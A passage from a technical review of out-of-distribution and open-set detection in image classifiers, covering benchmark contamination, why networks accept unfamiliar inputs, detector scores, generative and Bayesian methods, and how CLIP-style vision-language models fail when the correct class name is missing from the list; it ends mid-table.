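Vaze and colleagues selected two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, SSB-easy and SSB-hard, by closeness in meaning. Sometimes an unknown class overlaps with a known one, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. Sometimes a known object also appears in the picture, like a plate next to a table knife or a zebra in a set of striped textures.

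Detectors lose points for recognizing a known object in a test image that is labeled unfamiliar. In one example, the image showed a flying fox, which isn't an ImageNet-1K class, in front of oranges, which are. A strong network recognized the oranges and was penalized. A weaker network classified the image as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so the result counted as a correct rejection. Contamination of this kind therefore makes detectors look worse than they are, and it penalizes good ones more.

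The share of supposedly unknown pictures that show known objects also grows with the list of known classes. A hayfield is a fair unknown for a classifier with 50 classes that don't include hay, but not once the list grows to 1,000 and includes it. Part of the rise that Huang and Li measured must come from this. If a perfect detector accepted the known objects in Places as often as other known pictures, it would accept about 57% of the set. Their grouping method accepted 49.5%, so it was apparently rejecting many pictures that it should have accepted. The plant set contains almost no known objects, so its rise from 21.0% to 63.4% is much better evidence that extra classes make unknowns harder to detect.

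Test sets can also be too easy. Zhang and colleagues left two older sets out of OpenOOD because obvious processing artifacts make their images trivial to reject.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) shows how much cleaning still matters by listing the best current FPR95 on each popular set before and after removing pictures with known objects. The rate falls from 30.0% to 7.3% on SSB-easy and from 33.1% to 24.0% on SSB-hard. The full sets look about equally difficult, but after cleaning, the rate on SSB-hard is about three times the rate on SSB-easy. The cleaned samples are small (151 and 208 pictures), but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

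Bitterwolf and colleagues also built their own clean set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). It has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and they inspected every picture themselves.

### Whether more accurate classifiers reject better

Vaze and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion than Huang and Li. Across the small tests, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Part of the correlation arises because networks score high on both measures with digits and lower on both with TinyImageNet. But the two measures also rose together when they improved the training on TinyImageNet alone.

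On ImageNet, the correlation across different network designs was 0.88 for the hard unknowns and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99.

One proposed explanation for why more accurate classifiers are better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs is calibration. A perfectly calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable warning. But calibration concerns only known classes, so it doesn't limit how confident a network can be about something it has never seen.

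The two findings are compatible because Vaze and colleagues compared better and worse classifiers for the same classes, while Huang and Li added classes, which usually lowers accuracy. *Open-world machine learning* (2024) describes a result by Cen and co-workers that helps connect the findings. They found that pictures of known classes that a classifier mislabels have about the same uncertainty as pictures of unknown classes.

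Huang and Li's classifier for 1,000 classes mislabels about 25% of known pictures. A threshold that rejects only 5% of known pictures must accept at least 80% of the mislabelled ones, even if every picture it rejects is mislabelled. If unknown pictures have the same scores as mislabelled ones, it accepts at least 80% of them too. The measured share of unknown pictures accepted was 77%. With the same 5% rejection rate, a classifier that mislabelled only 5% of known pictures could in principle reject all of its mislabelled pictures and nearly all unknown ones.

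Later work has found limits to the link:

- Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet that was 76% accurate with two transformers, a newer type of network, that were 81% and 82% accurate. The transformers had no clear advantage in rejection.
- Bitterwolf and colleagues found that softmax rejection improved steadily with accuracy, but the relationship disappeared when they gave each network its best detector. Networks trained only on ImageNet-1K then performed about equally well.
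- Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same ResNet, which differed only in how engineers had trained them. Rejection improved with accuracy at first, then declined once advanced training methods pushed accuracy above that of the standard version.

The last result is the most direct challenge because the network design stays the same. Changes that improve accuracy can help or harm rejection, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which.

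Training on more data beforehand helps more consistently. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the largest gains came from networks that had first learned the roughly 21,000 classes of the full ImageNet. The improvement was not substantially different for unknown classes that overlapped with those 21,000, which suggests that the gains did not come merely from having seen the unknown classes before. However, several networks with other kinds of pretraining were among the most accurate but still poor at rejecting unknown inputs.

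Good features don't eliminate confident mistakes either. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested a bird species classifier built on DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled pictures. The classifier accepted 16% of all birds from unknown species, but 44% of those it gave at least 90% confidence.

### Near and far unknowns

OpenOOD offers a second check on the effect of adding classes, because it uses the same unknown pictures for a classifier with 200 ImageNet classes and one with all 1,000. The near unknowns are SSB-hard and NINCO. The far ones are the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. These are some of its AUROC figures:

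| Score | Near, 200 classes | Near, 1,000 classes | Far, 200 classes | Far, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.901 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.825 | 0.759 | 0.909 | 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.816 | 0.711 | 0.932 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.824 | 0.782 | 0.939 | 0.957 |

Zhang and colleagues applied 19 scores to ordinary classifiers with shorter and longer lists of classes. With the longer list, of 1,000 classes, 18 of the scores did worse on near unknowns, which resemble the known classes. The losses were smaller on far unknowns, and ASH, which simplifies the network's features before computing a score, improved. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the classifier with 1,000 classes was a larger network and SSB-hard contains more known objects when the list is longer. Still, the results suggest that a longer list mainly makes near unknowns harder to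 reject.

With 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues couldn't sort the unknowns into "near" and "far" by meaning, so they sorted them by how well detectors did on them. This guaranteed a gap in detector performance between the two groups, though not the size of the gap.

Two papers from 2026 show the same pattern. The table gives FPR95 from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which proposes a new score, and from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, where the better score is the entropy-based GEN.

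| Unknown pictures | Softmax, *Vendi Novelty Scores* | New score, *Vendi Novelty Scores* | Softmax, *Dataset Identity* | GEN, *Dataset Identity* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 37% | 15% | 27% | 12% |
| OpenImage-O | 49% | 26% | 44% | 24% |
| Textures | 61% | 43% | 53% | 40% |
| NINCO | 61% | 42% | 61% | 49% |
| SSB-hard | 81% | 70% | 75% | 69% |

Better scores more than halve the errors on plants but barely reduce them on SSB-hard. A score that works well on one network also may not work well on another. ASH, the best score for far unknowns on OpenOOD's ResNet, had an average AUROC of 0.454 on the transformer in *Vendi Novelty Scores*, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

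The best combinations of network and score do much better than the results in this table. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that the lowest FPR95 on the plants is now 1.2%, so the set on which softmax failed badly in 2021 is close to solved. The lowest FPR95 is 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes as a hand-curated set of 637 unknown classes.

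*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also introduces a harder set of 655 unknown pictures from ImageNet's validation set. They come from the same source as the known test pictures, so a detector can't rely on a difference in source. The best FPR95 on this set is 65.0%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the best scoring method varies between sets and an engineer has to choose one before seeing the unknown pictures.

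An average can also hide complete failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues broke down the results of their best detector on NINCO by class:

| Unknown class | Accepted | Usual wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Doughnut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |

The pictures contain enough information to tell these apart. A similar network trained on the full ImageNet, which has a fur seal class, correctly identified 92% of the Galápagos fur seals. Adding a class can therefore fix errors on that class, even if having more classes makes other unfamiliar inputs harder to reject.

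Detection can also fail on images very unlike the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested plain black, white and grey images, which a camera might produce when it fails or its lens is covered. With one common type of network, the Mahalanobis score flagged none of them as unfamiliar, although it was among the best scores on natural photographs.

The number of unknown classes seems to matter much less than how closely they resemble the known ones. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.006. Choosing unknown classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06 on ImageNet, and by about 0.09 on a test with 100 known bird species.

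### New conditions and new classes together

In all these tests, the known pictures look much like the training pictures. OpenOOD's *full-spectrum* test removes that advantage by adding pictures of known objects with blur, noise and other corruptions, drawings and other stylized versions of them, and a new set of ordinary photographs. The system should accept all of these and still reject the unknown classes.

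Softmax's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near unknowns and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far unknowns. Most other scores also lost more than 0.10 on near unknowns. The detectors tend to treat a blurred dog as a new kind of object. Grouping had done poorly in the standard test but dropped the least, from 0.729 to 0.662.

Some of those rejections are useful, since the classifier labelled only 54% of the mixed known pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues count them as failures anyway, because a person wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still described the full-spectrum test as challenging.

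Varying the training pictures can help prepare a classifier for new conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies, raised the best full-spectrum AUROC on near unknowns to 0.697. It also gave the best result in the standard test, 0.822, so making a classifier tolerate changed conditions doesn't always make it worse at rejecting new classes.

Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) study a harder version in *Domain Expansion and Boundary Growth for Open-Set Single-Source Domain Generalization*. A network learns from a single kind of picture, such as photographs, and must then handle both known and unknown classes in another kind, such as sketches. They say that existing open-set methods fail under these conditions. Their method removes the backgrounds from training pictures, varies the style and adds outline drawings, so that the network relies on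 the object's shape. It improved on an earlier method, especially in recognizing unknown classes. The reasoning is the same as in the radar experiments that blanked out the ground around each vehicle.

Another approach updates the network on incoming pictures while it is in use, so that it adapts to new conditions. If some of those pictures show unknown classes, the network may learn from them as if they were known. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested four such methods on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The methods struggled to do well on known and unknown classes at the same time, and those designed to keep unknown pictures out of their updates did so imperfectly.

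## Experiments that show why unfamiliar inputs are accepted

Li and colleagues ran a series of controlled experiments to find out why classifiers accept unfamiliar pictures, since benchmarks measure only how often they do. They argue that a classifier trained only on known classes can indicate that an input's features are unusual or that its label is uncertain, but a detector has to determine whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. An input from inside that distribution can have unusual features or an uncertain label, and one from outside it can have neither.

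### Dogs that pass as cats and trucks

Li and colleagues trained a small network, a ResNet-18, on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of new pictures from these classes correctly. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

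Detecting fur or a face may be enough to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks. Dogs have both features, and training never required the network to distinguish them from cats.

A network can accept unknown inputs that don't look like any known class. An even smaller network, trained to tell cars from trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for the dogs were distributed almost exactly like those for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated them.

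### The error that no detector can remove

A network with only two or three classes is easy to fool, so Li and colleagues also studied networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses the network's features to separate known from unknown pictures, on examples of both and tested it on new pictures from the same two sources. A real detector gets no examples of the unknown pictures in advance, so if even the oracle fails, the features probably lack the information needed to tell the two apart. They call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect score, 1 − AUROC, the *irreducible error*. On difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, the oracle could not fully separate known from unknown pictures.

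The error is irreducible only for a given network, since another network may learn better features. The oracle is also limited to flat boundaries, but this may not matter much. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, a linear classifier of this kind averaged an AUROC of 0.989 across 11 ImageNet networks, and a small neural network using the same features averaged 0.991.

A bigger problem is that the oracle may learn to recognize a particular dataset, perhaps by its typical backgrounds or framing, without learning anything general about unfamiliar objects. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* tests for this by fitting the classifier to some unknown datasets and scoring it on another. The table gives the average AUROC.

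| Unknown pictures used for fitting | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| From the dataset in the test | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| From other datasets only | 0.917 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, most of the gain disappears when the test dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, the fitted classifier does worse than a score that uses no unknown pictures. The gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle is therefore larger than the improvement a better general-purpose detector could achieve.

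### Useful features among useless ones

A detector can miss unfamiliar inputs even when the network's features contain the information needed to recognize them. Suppose a network has 1,000 features that vary independently among known inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. Unknown inputs differ only in that one feature is shifted by 3. If the detector uses that feature alone, the squared distance from the centre averages 1 for known inputs and 10 for unknown ones, and AUROC is 0.97. If it uses all 1,000, the averages are 1,000 and 1,009, and AUROC falls to 0.56, because the difference of 9 is small compared with the standard deviation of the known inputs' squared distances, which is about 45.

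Li and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, choosing the number that best separated known pictures from a particular set of unknown ones. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. But they needed examples of the unknown pictures to choose the combinations, and the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made plants and textures harder to detect.

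*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) independently measured a similar gap in 19 settings drawn from seven datasets. A linear classifier trained with labelled examples of the unknown class separated it from the known ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only to known inputs closed the gap. When the unknown class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, for example, the classifier reached 0.88, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

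Balachandran also found a failure that had nothing to do with features. A detector for office documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test counted memos as unknown, but the network had trained on them, and they were among the detector's examples of familiar documents. After Balachandran removed the memos from training and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a good reason to check whether the network has already seen the "unknown" class.

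### Doubt about the label

A picture of a desk may contain a monitor, a keyboard and a mug, each of which is an ImageNet class. A classifier that must choose one label can be uncertain about this picture even though it is familiar, because several labels are correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find familiar pictures like this, then tried to separate them from the unfamiliar pictures in ImageNet-OOD with scores based on the classifier's outputs. The AUROC was only about 0.6. The classifiers tested included a very large network trained on pictures from the internet, so the problem isn't limited to weak models.

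Networks also make the opposite error. They are often confident about close-ups of striped patterns, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and the output-based scores were no better than guessing on them. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknown pictures, softmax had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, the energy score and entropy also averaged above 60%. One of the three sets, Textures, includes many pictures of known objects, so some of these acceptances were correct. ImageNet-OOD was curated to avoid this problem, and most networks did worse on it.

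Krumpl and colleagues measured how much detection depends on whether the classifier labels the known pictures correctly. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of known pictures from unknown ones, averaged over their 56 ResNet versions.

| Score | Correctly labelled known pictures | Mislabelled known pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 |
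| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The softmax result supports the argument by Li and colleagues, since much of the score's success comes from recognizing pictures that are easy to label. But GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at many layers of the same network, does equally well on both groups. It is also no better than chance at predicting which known pictures the network will mislabel. So a score from an ordinary classifier can separate unfamiliarity from doubt about the label. However, these averages include handwritten digits and synthetic images, which differ from photographs in simple ways, so we can't tell from them whether GRAM would detect a new species of seal.

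### A test on brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, separated the two kinds of problem more directly. They trained a classifier to tell normal from abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They then altered the test recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital, such as swapping channels or using the wrong sampling rate. Because each altered recording had an original version for comparison, differences between patients couldn't explain the results.

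Softmax and other classifier scores were mostly close to chance at detecting the alterations. SITN, a method Bomatter and Gouk had developed with a colleague, did much better. It uses a generative model to convert each recording into noise, then checks whether the result looks like a random sample from the model's noise distribution. For the strongest change in sampling rate, its AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.383 for softmax.

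They also measured how well each method protected the diagnosis. In the mixed test below, half of the recordings had the wrong sampling rate.

| Rejection method | Unaltered: share kept | Unaltered: accuracy | Mixed: share kept | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Softmax | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

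Softmax identified difficult cases among the normal recordings but filtered out almost none of the altered ones. SITN removed nearly all the altered recordings but did not identify which of the others were difficult. Using both gave the best accuracy, which is a practical reason to measure label uncertainty and unfamiliarity separately. However, the alterations were changes in conditions, and the test included no new class of brain activity.

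### Training on unfamiliar examples

One remedy is to show the network some unfamiliar inputs during training. Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its predictions evenly across the classes when shown a collection of outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new objects but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers in training.

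Outlier exposure also made the network worse at recognizing known objects under new conditions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on pictures of the same classes from other collections and on pictures with blur, fog or noise. The network had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of pictures, apparently including unusual pictures of known objects. That is a serious drawback for a system whose conditions are becoming more varied, although the experiment used one small network and one set of outliers. The benefit may also shrink in larger domains, since *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* reports that Wang and colleagues found it fades as the benchmark grows.

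Another option is to add an "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the "other" class.

They still consider an extra class the most natural fix for a classifier, provided its examples represent the unknown inputs that will appear. A food-sorting line that mostly encounters the same kinds of stones and plastic might meet this condition, but the next unfamiliar object on a public road may be unlike any before it.

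### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods measure how much predictions differ among many versions of a model that fit the training data. An ensemble approximates this by training several networks separately. The disagreement, called *epistemic uncertainty*, is supposed to be high where the model lacks data.

Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the model trains on more known inputs, even though unknown inputs remain just as unfamiliar. A simple case is a model that fits a straight line through the origin. If the inputs and the measurement noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the model's uncertainty about the line's height at a point x is about x ÷ √n after n examples. At x = 10, far outside the data, the uncertainty is 1 after 100 examples and 0.1 after 10,000. The extra examples are evidence about inputs near 10 only if the line stays straight that far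 out.

They found the same effect when they trained a Bayesian final layer to recognize aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from a network's features. With more training data, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary non-Bayesian network.

This objection doesn't apply equally to all Bayesian models. A Gaussian process, for instance, can be flexible enough to remain uncertain far from its data, however many examples it has elsewhere. Ensembles can also help by averaging out random errors, whether or not disagreement among their members measures unfamiliarity. They did so in the radar test by Flynn and colleagues once the networks had trained on some real images.

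### Larger pretrained networks

Larger networks trained on more varied pictures should learn more features, including some that the known classes don't require. Li and colleagues agree that this helps. The largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million pictures. With the maximum logit as the score, a classifier based on it accepted 45% of ImageNet-OOD at the usual threshold, while a ResNet-50 accepted 80%.

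Even so, its irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best detector did clearly worse than the oracle. Li and colleagues conclude that scaling adds the necessary features very slowly, and that detectors still have to find them.

Some of the gain from pretraining may also come from having seen the unknown classes before. Among 54 networks, Li and colleagues saw a jump in performance for those pretrained on the full ImageNet, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference of this kind on their test set, so it isn't clear how much prior exposure matters.

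Newer results support scaling more strongly. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector used features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without any class labels. With 200 ImageNet classes as the known classes, its AUROC was 0.865 on SSB-hard and 0.908 on NINCO. In OpenOOD, softmax on an ordinary classifier averaged 0.833 on these two sets. The argument about cats and trucks is weaker here because the network didn't learn its features by sorting the known classes.

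The choice of detector also mattered less with larger networks. The average AUROC gap between the Mahalanobis detector and a more complicated one shrank from 0.093 on the small DINOv3 to 0.005 on the large one. If the features are good enough, a simple detector may be able to use them without information about which ones matter. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise found that a nearest-neighbour score on unmodified DINOv2 features outperformed earlier approaches, although it shows examples where the features still separate known and unknown pictures poorly.

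Near unknowns remain difficult for models of every size tested so far. On the 655 hard pictures from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best detector for a ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 80%. A DINOv3 network with 6.7 billion parameters reduced this only to 64%.

### Generative models

A generative model learns how the inputs themselves are distributed, not only what separates the known classes. Li and colleagues argue that this is still not enough to decide whether an input is unknown, because a low likelihood means only that the input is rare among known inputs. The detector must also consider how likely the input would be among unknown ones.

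An example with single numbers instead of pictures illustrates this. Known inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unknown inputs follow the same curve with mean 2. The model is a bell curve with mean μ, and the detector rejects inputs to which the model assigns a low likelihood. When μ is 0, the model fits the known inputs perfectly, but its AUROC is only 0.86 because it assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although an input of 2 is far more likely to be unknown. Moving μ to −2 makes the model a poor description of the known inputs but raises its AUROC to 0.92. Moving μ further left never lowers the AUROC, so by this measure the best value is minus infinity.

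However, the poor model does better only because its mean is shifted away from the unknown inputs. If the unknown inputs had a mean of −2, the model with μ at −2 would have an AUROC of 0.14, while the accurate one would still have 0.86. The example proves that better modelling doesn't always mean better detection, but it is not a reason to prefer bad models when the unknown inputs could lie on either side of the known ones.

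Li and colleagues found similar conflicts in real models. As they made a model of ImageNet features less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD. A Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well on plants. Although it had never trained on textures, it could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy copies.

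Likelihood also depends on distinctions that may be irrelevant to the user. Suppose the known inputs are half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, all equally common within their species. A model that captures these frequencies gives each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed. A detector based on this probability would rate dogs as much more unfamiliar than cats, although both are known.

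The EEG experiment was more favourable to generative models, although plain likelihood failed, sometimes completely. When Bomatter and Gouk removed the frequencies above 15 Hz, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.016, meaning the model nearly always assigned a higher likelihood to the altered recording than to an unaltered one. A *typicality* score, which flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods, reached 0.975 with the same model. SITN reached 0.990, but only 0.604 on the mildest removal of low frequencies.

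Whether an input looks typical still depends on what the detector measures. An input of 1,000 random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 usually has a length, as a vector, close to 32. An input of all zeros has length 0, which is extremely unusual, but its average is 0, which is normal. Li and colleagues see no general rule for choosing between such measures.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend the likelihood ratio as a principled alternative. It compares an input's likelihood under a model of known inputs with its likelihood under a model that stands in for unknown ones. In the bell-curve example, this ratio gives the best possible AUROC, 0.92. But the second model has to describe the unknown inputs reasonably well, which again requires some idea of what they will be.

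### When an imperfect detector is useful

A user may care more about whether the system's answer is right than about where the input came from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* proposes judging detectors by how many incorrect predictions they discard, and warns that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. Softmax's tendency to flag ambiguous but familiar pictures is an advantage by this standard, since the classifier often mislabels them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report in *ImageNet-OOD* that complex detectors do about as well as softmax or worse at catching incorrect predictions.

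*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues that detectors are most valuable for catching subtle changes in conditions that reduce accuracy. In a case study of software that outlines polyps in medical images, the paper estimates that this use of detectors would cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. A detector that misses some unfamiliar inputs is still worth using if the errors it prevents cost more than its false alarms.

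The burden of false alarms and referrals depends on who handles them. In the mixed EEG test, the combined system kept its accuracy at 84.1% by declining to classify 56% of the recordings. If a hospital's equipment were set up incorrectly half the time, its neurologists would have to read more than half the recordings themselves, or someone would have to fix the equipment.

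## Vision-language models given new class lists and new domains

To add a class to an ordinary image classifier, engineers have to collect pictures and train it again. With a vision-language model such as CLIP, they only have to type the new name, so one model can serve many domains. Such a model might also seem to handle unfamiliar objects easily, since its training pictures from the internet include so many kinds of objects.

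### Classifying a picture against a list of names

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each converts its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training on captioned pictures gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The system classifies a new picture in four steps:

1. Turn each name in the query set into a phrase, such as "a photo of a tank", and compute its embedding.
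2. Compute the picture's embedding.
3. Measure the similarity between the picture and each phrase, usually as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
4. Output the name with the highest similarity.

The last step always returns a name from the query set, even if none of the names fits the image. Suppose the query set is "tank, truck, bus" and a picture of a combine harvester has similarities of 0.21, 0.24 and 0.19 to those names. The system answers "truck". The phrase "a photo of a combine harvester" might have scored 0.31, but it wasn't in the query set. More training data can improve the embeddings, but it doesn't change how the system picks an answer.

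### Removing the right name from the list

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this problem. They had models classify each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set twice. The models first chose from all 1,000 class names, and the researchers recorded the correct answers. The models then chose from the other 999 names, with the picture's own class removed, so every answer was wrong. A good rejection score would be high for the correct answers and low for the wrong ones.

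The six models tested included CLIP, SigLIP and LanguageBind. When the threshold kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct. Raising the threshold until 95% of accepted answers were correct kept only about 3% to 11% of the correct answers.

These percentages depend on how many of the pictures belong to a missing class. With no threshold, 38% of CLIP's answers would have been correct, so a threshold that raised this to 46% removed few errors. At that setting, CLIP accepted about 69% of the pictures whose class was missing, and LanguageBind, the best of the six models, accepted about 53%. If the right name were missing for only one picture in 20, about 96% of LanguageBind's accepted answers would be correct at the same acceptance rate, ignoring ordinary mislabelling.

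The test is also harsh in two ways. Removing one breed of terrier leaves several similar breeds on the list, so many of the unknowns closely resemble classes still on it. Some answers counted as errors are also correct. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the pictures in 625 ImageNet classes and found that 38% deserved more than one label. As in the test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked, a model loses points for naming another object in such a picture.

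Miller and colleagues conclude that softmax is worse at catching a missing class than ordinary mislabelling. For LanguageBind, a threshold strict enough for 95% precision kept 63% of correct answers when the errors were mislabelled pictures, but only 10.5% when they were pictures with a missing class. However, there were about 11,000 mislabelled pictures and 50,000 with a missing class, and more errors make any precision target harder to reach. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the number of errors, was almost the same for both (0.842 and 0.839). Cen and co-workers likewise found that classifiers are about as uncertain about mislabelled pictures as about unknown ones. More accurate models also tended to reject better, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary classifiers.

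### Searching for objects that are not there

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each one. Miller and colleagues tested seven detectors that accept a list of class names, using 4,952 pictures from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 labelled classes. For each picture, they removed from the list the names of all the labelled objects it contained. The detectors still produced between 23 and 300 boxes per picture, although most have a built-in "background" option for objects that aren't on the list.

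Most of these boxes had low scores, but so did many correct ones. When 95% of the correct boxes were kept, at best 22% of the accepted boxes were correct. One detector, ViLD, had an AUROC of 0.97, but only 7.5% of its accepted boxes were correct at that setting. It had produced 93 wrong boxes for every correct one, so even a small error rate let through far more wrong boxes than correct ones. ViLD was also the most accurate detector in the ordinary test, so the link between accuracy and rejection didn't hold for detectors.

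Newer detectors have the same difficulty in a milder form. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested two of them on finding a part that the researchers had removed from the picture. In one picture with a drinking fountain's drain hole removed, OWLv2 labelled the hole the water comes out of as the drain. Even at a confidence threshold low enough to allow this error, OWLv2 found only about 70% of the parts in the unaltered pictures.

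*Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) studies a robot that searches its stored pictures for an object a user names. When the object was absent, a language model that read captions of the pictures correctly reported this only 9% of the time. The paper also tests adding a visual check with Meta's model from *SAM 3* (2025), which outlines everything in a picture that matches a short phrase. Checking every stored picture raised the figure to 68%, and checking only a shortlist raised it to 78%. The shortlist did better because each extra picture gives the model another chance to detect an object that isn't there.

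### Why more names do not help

Miller and colleagues tested, on a small scale, the idea that a list of every noun in the language would leave nothing unknown. They added names from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, choosing names related to the ImageNet classes but not too closely. As the list grew, the models labelled fewer pictures correctly and got worse at rejecting pictures whose class was missing. As with extra templates in target recognition, each added name is another that an unfamiliar picture could match.

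Another method adds random strings, such as "braxl", to the class list and rejects a picture if it best matches one of them. With 2,500 of these strings, the model ImageBind made 22,872 errors on pictures whose class was missing from the list, down from 50,000. But its accuracy with the full list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because about 4,200 pictures that it had labelled correctly now matched a random string better. With CLIP, the strings mainly caught errors that a threshold would also have caught.

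Random embeddings, which are random numbers inserted directly rather than produced from text, had more extreme effects. When the researchers added 100 of them to a detector called Detic, it made no errors on missing classes and its precision was 100%, but it found only 371 of the 14,670 objects it had found before.

### Rankings that change with the domain

These tests used everyday photographs, but vision-language models are appealing because an operator can use the same model on images of aircraft one day and satellite images the next. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rejection score that works in one domain also works in others in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*. They applied seven scores to CLIP on seventeen datasets, then compared CLIP with two newer models, SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, on a slightly different collection of datasets.

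Four of the scores are familiar: softmax, the maximum logit, energy and the Mahalanobis distance. In this setting the logits are the similarities between the picture and the names. The other three were designed for vision-language models:

- MCM is a softmax score with a high temperature, so it depends on all the similarities and not only the largest few.
- GL-MCM adds a similar score for separate regions of the picture.
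- NegLabel adds thousands of WordNet words unlike the class names, and measures how much of the softmax probability still goes to the class names.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for six of the datasets, along with the mean and the worst result over sixteen. The researchers left one dataset out of the mean and the worst result because its pictures overlapped with the unknown ones.

| Score | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite | Infographics | CIFAR-100 | Digits | Mean | Worst |
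|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 68 | 77 | 98 | 90 | 87 | 35 | 63.7 | 98 |
| Maximum logit | 75 | 2 | 61 | 100 | 65 | 24 | 51.3 | 100 |
| Energy | 97 | 21 | 22 | 100 | 78 | 33 | 68.1 | 100 |
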